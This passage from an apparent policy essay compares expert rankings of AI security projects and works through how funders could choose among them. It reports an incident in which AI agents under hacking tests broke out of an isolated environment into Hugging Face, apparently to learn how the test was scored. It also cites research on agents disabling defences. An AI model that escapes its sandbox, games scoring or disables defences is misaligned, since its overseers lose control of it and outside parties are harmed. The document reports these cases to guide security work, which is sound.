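The survey gives scores for all 76 remaining areas, while the agenda publishes only its top-ranked ones, so the survey is a better test of whether important work is harder. Areas rated more important also tended to be rated easier, with a correlation of about +0.5 between average importance and average tractability.

Enthusiasm may explain some of that, because the same people answered both questions and someone who loves a field may rate it highly on each. The agenda avoided this by using separate panels. Among the 13 security areas, the two ratings correlate at only about 0.1, but on average these areas were rated more important than the other 63 (4.03 against 3.78) and harder (3.25 against 3.59). So security may be an unusually hard field whose most important projects are no harder than the rest.

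### Where the IAPS survey and the agenda agree

Both panels thought confidential computing was important and difficult. It ranked fourth of 68 projects for importance in the agenda and tied for seventh of 76 areas in the survey. Both also favoured working out what attacks AI makes possible. An IAPS area on measuring cyber threats from advanced AI ranked ninth for promise. The agenda's two similar projects, threat modelling and implications analysis, ranked sixth and ninth for cost-effectiveness.

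Other projects are harder to match.

| Project in the agenda | Importance rank in the agenda | Nearest IAPS area | IAPS importance | IAPS tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for agents | 3 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | 9 | Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | 9 | Tamper-proofing | 3.57 | 3.57 |
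| Formal verification | 10 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 |

The hardware project could belong to either of two IAPS areas, and the panels agree that it is very important under only one of them. The two formal verification entries share a name, but the IAPS area mostly concerns proofs about AI models themselves, while the agenda's project would prove that a system prevents specific actions, such as a model copying itself out.

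Judgements about work on AI agents depend heavily on the question asked. Permission frameworks for agents have one of the highest implied costs in the agenda, while the IAPS panel thought $10 million would achieve a lot in agent oversight. Both can be right, because the agenda's project is much broader than the work the panel considered.

The formulas differ too. Average tractability in the survey ranges only from 2.33 to 4.33, so difficulty lowers an area's promise score by less than half relative to the easiest area, whereas the agenda's implied costs vary about 560-fold. As a result, confidential computing ranks 23rd of 76 for promise but last of the agenda's 20 published projects for cost-effectiveness, although neither panel thought it was easy. The agenda also counts existing projects, which the survey doesn't.

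IAPS left policy out of its survey, so the survey has no equivalent of the deterrence strategy, intelligence sharing or public-private partnerships. It therefore can't be used to check the agenda's top two places.

The two exercises are also not fully independent. O'Brien and colleagues thank Buck Shlegeris, one of the agenda's authors, for his feedback. They also cite the 2024 RAND report on securing model weights as an example of work in two of the eight difficult areas, and they recruited respondents mainly by inviting each example's first author. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author and a senior author of the agenda, would therefore have been on the invitation list. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether he answered. The agreement on protecting weights is still some evidence, but it is partly agreement among people in one small field who read the same reports.

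### Rankings of biological safeguards and AI risks

RAND researchers ranked remedies in a neighbouring field. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, collected proposals for stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons. They arranged these by the step of the process that each would block, and judged how feasible and effective each was likely to be. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), names seven strategies to develop first:

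- removing dangerous knowledge from models, which combines five measures
- filtering what goes into and comes out of AI tools for biological design
- using AI agents for biosecurity
- paying people who find safety flaws
- enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment
- improving the detection of outbreaks and the tracing of attacks
- checking data and activity logs before making DNA to order

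Like the agenda's two lists, this one mixes technical tools with work that only governments can do. But it combines feasibility and impact in a single choice, so a reader can't see which very effective measures it left out because they were hard to carry out.

Both judgements are also forecasts about measures with little track record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many safeguards against biological misuse "have not been thoroughly tested" and that people can remove them from models whose weights are public. For example, in July 2026, ten months after the RAND working paper, an international group was still calling for research into reliable ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

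*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It lists priorities for areas such as cyber misuse, biological security and AI agents but doesn't rank them. Leaving them unranked probably makes it easier for rival companies and countries to sign the same document, but a funder who can afford three projects can't use the list to choose among dozens.

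MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks risks rather than remedies. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks in a three-round Delphi process. They expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information.

The experts estimated that if governments and companies added no new measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective measures, they estimated that only five would stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

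Comparing the two futures roughly shows which risks the experts thought people could reduce. Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five most severe risks, but they drop below 10% when people take practical measures. The comparison can't rank projects, though, because it describes the effect of many measures together. For example, if the best available project reduced a risk's 100 units of harm by 1%, it would prevent 1 unit, while a project that halved a smaller risk's 20 units would prevent 10.

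### Can experts predict what will work?

Researchers have tested some expert judgements that, unlike importance ratings, have a right answer. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives and messages would affect people's effort on a simple task. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, which shows how much averaging a panel's judgements can help.

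Experts as a group also beat non-experts at predicting how large the effects would be, but not at ranking the 15 treatments correctly. The experiment's results were much easier to predict than those of a security programme, since everyone knew exactly what the researchers would do and how they would measure it.

Grant review is closer to what the agenda's panels did. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that projects with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after allowing for the applicants' track records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the better-scoring grants and found that the scores poorly predicted which of them would be most productive.

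These results are compatible because reviewers, like those at the machine-learning conference, can tell strong proposals from weak ones more easily than they can rank the strong ones. If the same is true of AI security, an item's place in the agenda's top twenty is more informative than whether it ranks third or ninth. However, the grant studies can't show what the rejected proposals would have achieved, and a widely cited paper may not have made anyone safer.

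AI is also hard to forecast, and experts have often underestimated how fast it would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In its 2026 paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute reported that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

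An error of this kind would change the order of a list as well as the dates. If AI improves faster than the raters expected, attacks by AI agents will matter sooner, and projects that are mostly writing code or proofs will take less effort. A deterrence strategy will still need several departments to agree, so the agenda's effort scores would be most out of date for software.

Researchers will soon be able to test some expert judgements. The two years in the IAPS question end in early 2027, so they could then check whether areas that received about $10 million made measurable progress. Researchers would learn less about areas that received nothing.

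The MIT probabilities cover the period to 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but it is still high enough that five years without a catastrophe would count against the forecast if no new measures had been taken. If governments and companies had acted, the same outcome would be much harder to interpret.

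### How quickly a ranking ages

The field changes faster than people can survey it. O'Brien and colleagues published about two months after their survey closed, and they acknowledge that new challenges had already appeared. They suggest a continuously updated version. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus followed a meeting in April 2025. In 2026 the Consensus added a fourth main area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. RAND returned to biology less than a year after its list of seven strategies, with an August report that has nine, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

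An incident in July 2026 seems to test one of the agenda's ratings directly. While OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks in an environment meant to be isolated, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

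The agenda's experts gave threat modelling of AI as an attacker an importance score of 29.13, which ranked it fourteenth among the 20 published projects. The published figures imply that six of the fourteen participants didn't rate it and the other eight gave it two 5s, three 4s and three 3s.

One or two changed ratings would alter the result. If the incident led one of the three people who gave a 4 to give a 5, the score would rise to 40.38 and the project would rank sixth on importance. If it led two of them to do so, the score would be 51.63 and the project would rank first, ahead of the deterrence strategy.

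But the incident only loosely matches what the experts rated, which was a model attacking the infrastructure that hosts it at an attacker's direction. The July agents broke into another company's systems, and METR's explanation doesn't involve an attacker. Gekker and colleagues note that most of the proposed work would also help if a model attacked without being told to, and they cite research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited weaknesses or disabled defences when something got in their way. They refer readers worried about that case to the chapter on permission frameworks. That chapter ranked third on importance, so the panel as a whole is very unlikely to have overlooked the danger of agents acting without authorisation.

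One event can still be strong evidence about how likely such events are. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that such break-ins are rare (a 2% chance of one in any year) and a 20% chance that they are common (a 20% chance in any year). If a break-in then happens within a year, she should raise her probability that they are common from 20% to 71%.

The break-in is much weaker evidence of how valuable a particular project is. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it already knew they might be able to attack computers. A better threat model might have shown where they could get out, but stronger isolation or tighter permissions might have helped more. To raise the rating for threat modelling, an expert needs a reason to think this project would have prevented the break-in or made it less harmful.

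Choosing which rating to check after seeing the news can also mislead. If each of the agenda's 68 projects had a 3% chance per year of a dramatic incident that made its rating look too low, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such incident in any given year, even if the ratings were as good as possible. A fair test would require stating in advance what kinds of incident would count for or against each rating, then following all 68 projects, including those where nothing happened.

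## Choosing what to fund or work on with two rankings

A funder with a fixed budget could work down the cost-effectiveness list until the money runs out. This gives the best possible result if the funder can pay for part of a project and get a proportional share of its benefit, no project's value depends on another, and the budget is small compared with what the field already spends. A large budget uses up the best opportunities, so each further dollar achieves less than the ranking implies. AI security work often doesn't meet these conditions.

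### When working down the list fails

Suppose a funder can choose among four invented projects, each of which is useless unless somebody pays for all of it.

| Invented project | Value | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource website | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Testing rules | 18 | 14 | 1.29 |
| Incident playbook | 12 | 11 | 1.09 |
| Secure facility | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |

With a budget of 100, a funder who works down the list buys the three small projects for 29 and gets a value of 39. The remaining 71 can't buy the facility, which costs 100 and is worth 50 on its own. Working down the list would be right if 71% of a facility gave 71% of the benefit, because the funder could then spend the remaining 71 on it and get a total value of 74.5.

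The best choice changes with the budget.

| Budget | Working down the list | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Website: 9 | Testing rules: 18 |
| 29 to 99 | Three small projects: 39 | Three small projects: 39 |
| 100 | Three small projects: 39 | Facility: 50 |
| 118 | Three small projects: 39 | Facility, website and testing rules: 77 |
| 129 | All four: 89 | All four: 89 |

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack in a bag with a weight limit. Four projects allow 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand, and twenty allow about a million, which a computer can check almost instantly.

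A shortcut is to exclude any project that costs more than the whole budget, then fund either the projects chosen by working down the cost-effectiveness ranking or the single most valuable remaining project, whichever is worth more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible value. If part-funding were possible, the best result would be the projects funded in order plus part of the first one that didn't fit. That part can't be worth more than the most valuable single project, so the two options together are worth at least as much as the best result, and the better one is worth at least half of it.

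The large projects do much worse in this comparison on the 2026 agenda's published scores. If implied cost were a price, the deterrence strategy would cost about 260 and have an importance of 46.89. A funder could buy the eight most cost-effective projects, from the resource hub to security standards, for about 250 and get a combined importance of 202. The deterrence strategy would need more than four times its published importance score to be the better purchase.

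That is possible, because raters had no way to mark a project as far more important than other projects they rated 5. Implied cost is also a poor guide to price because it includes crowding. But the knapsack problem alone isn't enough reason to fund the deterrence strategy first. Someone who wants to do that should also have a reason to think the scores greatly understate its value.

### Projects that need each other

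A security standard does little if nobody checks whether companies follow it, and an auditor can't check much without a standard. Suppose a standard and an audit protocol each cost 10. The standard alone is worth 4, the protocol alone 6, and the two together 40. A staff training course also costs 10 and is worth 12. With a budget of 20, a funder who ranks the three separately buys the course and the protocol, for a total value of 18 instead of the 40 they would get from the standard and the protocol. The simplest fix is to add the pair to the list as an extra entry that costs 20.

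Several projects in the agenda depend on others. Background checks scored 24.20 for importance, about half as much as intelligence sharing. But Gekker and colleagues write that companies without proper vetting can't get access to classified threat intelligence. Some of the value of intelligence sharing therefore depends on background checks.

Better intelligence would in turn improve other defences. Public reports cover only a fraction of the attacks on valuable targets, so people who write standards or red-teaming specifications need information from the agencies and large companies that see the rest. Red-teaming specifications rank third on cost-effectiveness, but the most demanding tests would rely partly on intelligence sharing, which has an implied cost more than 20 times that of the specifications. A team could still write a first version of the specifications from public information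 and revise it later.

Some work depends less strictly on earlier work. Gekker and colleagues divide implications analysis into collecting evidence about past cyber operations, building models from it, and using the models to set policy. Teams can work on all three at once, though the later work benefits a lot from the earlier. If a funder pays only for policy tools, those tools may be based on guesses.

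Projects can also overlap. Confidential computing and the tamper-resistant module both protect model weights while the model runs. If each would prevent eight of ten thefts, the two together can prevent at most ten, so adding their separate values would count some thefts twice. The module is probably years away, though, so confidential computing could be useful long before the overlap matters.

### Paying for a first step

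A cheap study can make an unattractive large project worth considering. Suppose a project costs 100, has a 20% chance of working, and would be worth 200 if it worked. Its expected value is 40, or 0.4 per unit of cost. Now suppose a study that costs 2 can show in advance whether the project will work. If the funder pays for the study first, and funds the project only if the study shows it will work, the expected cost is 2 + 20% × 100, or 22. The expected value is still 40, which is now about 1.8 per unit of cost.

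The study has this effect only because the funder can stop after a bad result, so it should test whatever is most likely to make the project fail. For the tamper-resistant module, that may be attackers' ability to copy a model by collecting its answers. Gekker and colleagues say that developers have to deal with this problem before the module can reach its full value, and that it remains unsolved for many uses. Research on it costs much less than designing a chip, and a bad result could save the funder the cost of the chip.

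Often somebody else has to pay for the rest of the work, so the value of a study depends on how much it raises the chance that they do. Suppose a deterrence strategy would bring 100 units more value than the same effort could bring elsewhere, and a study of it costs 2 units. If the study raises the chance that officials finish the strategy from 10% to 15%, it is worth 5 units. If it raises the chance only to 11%, it is worth 1 unit, which is less than it costs, even though the strategy itself would be valuable.

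Gekker and colleagues suggest studies that might raise the chance, such as a review of the US government's existing legal powers to respond to attacks on AI systems. Officials could then spend their time on decisions only they can make.

### Two lists made without a panel

Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving but was writing in a personal capacity, compared areas of AI security by importance and neglectedness. Five problems made the shortlist:

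- protecting models from theft and tampering
- controlling who can use powerful models, to prevent misuse
- checking what people are using large amounts of computing power for
- using AI workers safely even if nobody can trust them
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission.

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on these problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40–60 people working full-time. Only 5–15 worked on permissions and monitoring for untrusted AI workers, while 120–150 worked on securing AI-generated code. The agenda's experts ranked similar projects third and fifth on importance, with scores of 46 and 41. If Chaver's counts are roughly right, a newcomer with suitable skills would probably add more by working on permissions.

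Chaver also describes how a proposal becomes a protection that people use. A policy research group defines the problem and suggests a solution, engineers build a working version, and organisations adopt it because a company sells it, a standard includes it or a regulator requires it. For example, IAPS promoted a way to verify where AI chips are, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

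This sequence helps a funder see which kind of work is missing. In Chaver's view, the research groups are the most developed part of the field. Outside the AI companies, there is often nobody to build what they propose, and few technical standards are ready to go into law. If an area has four good reports and no prototype, a fifth report is probably a poor use of money. With a single cost-effectiveness score for the whole area, a fifth report and a first prototype would rank equally.

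The shortlist is one person's work, and Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow. The counts probably missed independent and unpublished research. Chaver also warns that the problems aren't necessarily easy, and one of the arguments Chaver lists against working on security is that it might be intractable. Anyone using the shortlist has to judge difficulty separately.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, used a different rule. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to help build the ability to "pace" automated AI research. The researchers weren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, as they explain in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They therefore looked for policies that nobody would much regret if the danger turned out to be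 small. Each policy should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the dangers of automated research prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

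Criteria like these are useful when experts disagree about the future. Suppose strict limits on AI research would be worth 60 if automated research is dangerous and −30 if it isn't, while a better-staffed testing agency would be worth 40 if it is dangerous and 10 if it isn't. Someone who thinks danger is 80% likely would prefer the limits, which have an expected value of 42 against the agency's 34. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely would prefer the agency, by 25 to 15. If most panel members think danger is likely, the limits will get the higher average score, and a reader may not notice that the result depends on that belief. The agency ranks higher under the low-regret rule because it does some good either way.

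Two of the 23 recommendations in the IFP report resemble projects that the agenda's experts thought important. One is for several agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. The other is for intelligence agencies to counter threats to AI companies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes the recommendations as giving countries, especially the United States, more options. A study that lets a funder decide later offers the same kind of benefit.

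The criteria are less useful for choosing among policies that pass. The 23 policies include a data centre where outsiders could verify everything, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI. An expensive policy can pass if it has clear benefits whatever happens, and a cheap one can pass even if it achieves little. *Radical Optionality* sets an even lower bar, arguing that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, almost anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth its cost. Even if this is true, officials can't do everything in the same year and still have to choose what to do first.

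### A researcher, a foundation and a government

**An individual researcher** who wants to run a project should start from the cost-effectiveness list, because one person or a small team could begin several of its projects. She should then take her skills into account. Chaver hopes that people with hardware experience will develop security mechanisms for data centres instead of monitoring software for AI companies. A chip engineer might therefore do best on one part of confidential computing, even though audit protocols score almost 90 times as high on cost-effectiveness, because the scores compare whole projects and don't measure what she would add to each.

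Importance is more relevant to someone who joins an existing team, since she doesn't have to organise or pay for the whole project. She should check that the team lacks her skills. Chaver thinks work on the five shortlisted problems is short of mid-career security engineers, people who know AI hardware and infrastructure well, and people who can write standards. The problems use similar enough techniques that she should be able to switch to another fairly easily if the one she picks turns out to be intractable.

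**A foundation with $10 million** should also start from the cost-effectiveness list, then adjust for what others will fund, because the agenda's formula counts only existing efforts. For example, new laws give auditing firms a reason to write audit protocols. If there is a 70% chance that someone else would soon pay for equally good protocols, the foundation can expect to add only 30% of their value. This lowers the audit protocols' score from 1.74 to 0.52, below incident-reporting protocols at 0.59. The adjustment should be smaller if the foundation's grant would free the other funder to spend its money on something nearly as useful.

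The foundation is too small to replace government funding, since its $10 million would cover about six weeks of the minimum budget that IFP recommends for CAISI. But it could pay for a trial that a government might later expand. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a federal fellowship for researchers that would cost about $40 million a year at full scale and could begin with a $5–10 million pilot.

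The foundation could reasonably spend $6 million on tools and protocols that nobody else is likely to fund and $3 million on first steps towards the most important projects, and keep $1 million to maintain whatever people end up using. Holding some money back matters more than the exact shares, because the foundation will know more after the first grants.

**A government** should start from the importance list, because it can do work that nobody else can. It can also afford nearly all the cheap projects, so its main limit is more likely to be senior officials' time than money. Those officials would need to spend a lot of time on a deterrence strategy but almost none on a hub.

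The rankings mainly need correcting for who has the authority to act. Congress can create a budget but can't run an intelligence operation, and an agency may understand a problem without having the power to act on it. IFP wants the White House to settle such questions by making CAISI the central source of technical expertise and giving the National Security Agency a leading role in company security. No office is in charge of AI deterrence, so choosing one would be a sensible start.

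A government should also leave out work that companies will do anyway. Kraprayoon expects them to fix failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service, and to neglect the years of work needed to defend against states. He recommends small, fast grants for early research. For work with clear milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training AI, a government could set up a dedicated research organisation or promise to buy the finished product. He also wants officials to publish a yearly survey of progress and revise their priorities, which would help them correct a ranking before they build a long programme around it.

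### How to use a published ranking

1. **Group the projects into tiers.** Single ratings can move a project several places, so treat two projects as equal if changing one rating of each by one point could reverse their order. On this test, the agenda's eleven most important projects are all in the same tier. A funder can choose among them by skills, timing or cost without worrying about who came first.

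2. **Recalculate the scores on other scales.** The same four projects lead the published cost-effectiveness scores whether the calculation uses the steep scale or plain averages: the resource hub, audit protocols, red-teaming specifications and incident response playbooks. On the steep scale, though, the hub and the playbooks each owe their place to a single 5, so audit protocols and red-teaming specifications are safer choices.

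3. **Get a separate estimate of the cost.** Ask for the price of the exact work you would fund, including upkeep and the staff time that users would need. Then work out how wrong the published cost would have to be to change your decision. Audit protocols would have to cost almost ten times as much as their score implies before they fell to the level of the deterrence strategy. A written protocol is unlikely to exceed its estimate by that much, but a programme with full-time inspectors easily could.

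4. **Look for missing steps and other funders.** If a project needs a standard, a security clearance or an agency's approval, add that to its cost or fund the two together. If somebody else is likely to pay for the project anyway, reduce its value accordingly.

5. **Check the whole budget, then update the list.** Compare the small projects you would buy with the most valuable large project you could afford. After each grant, add the new project to the count of existing efforts. If no resource hub exists yet, for example, paying for the first one halves the score that the agenda's formula gives to a second.
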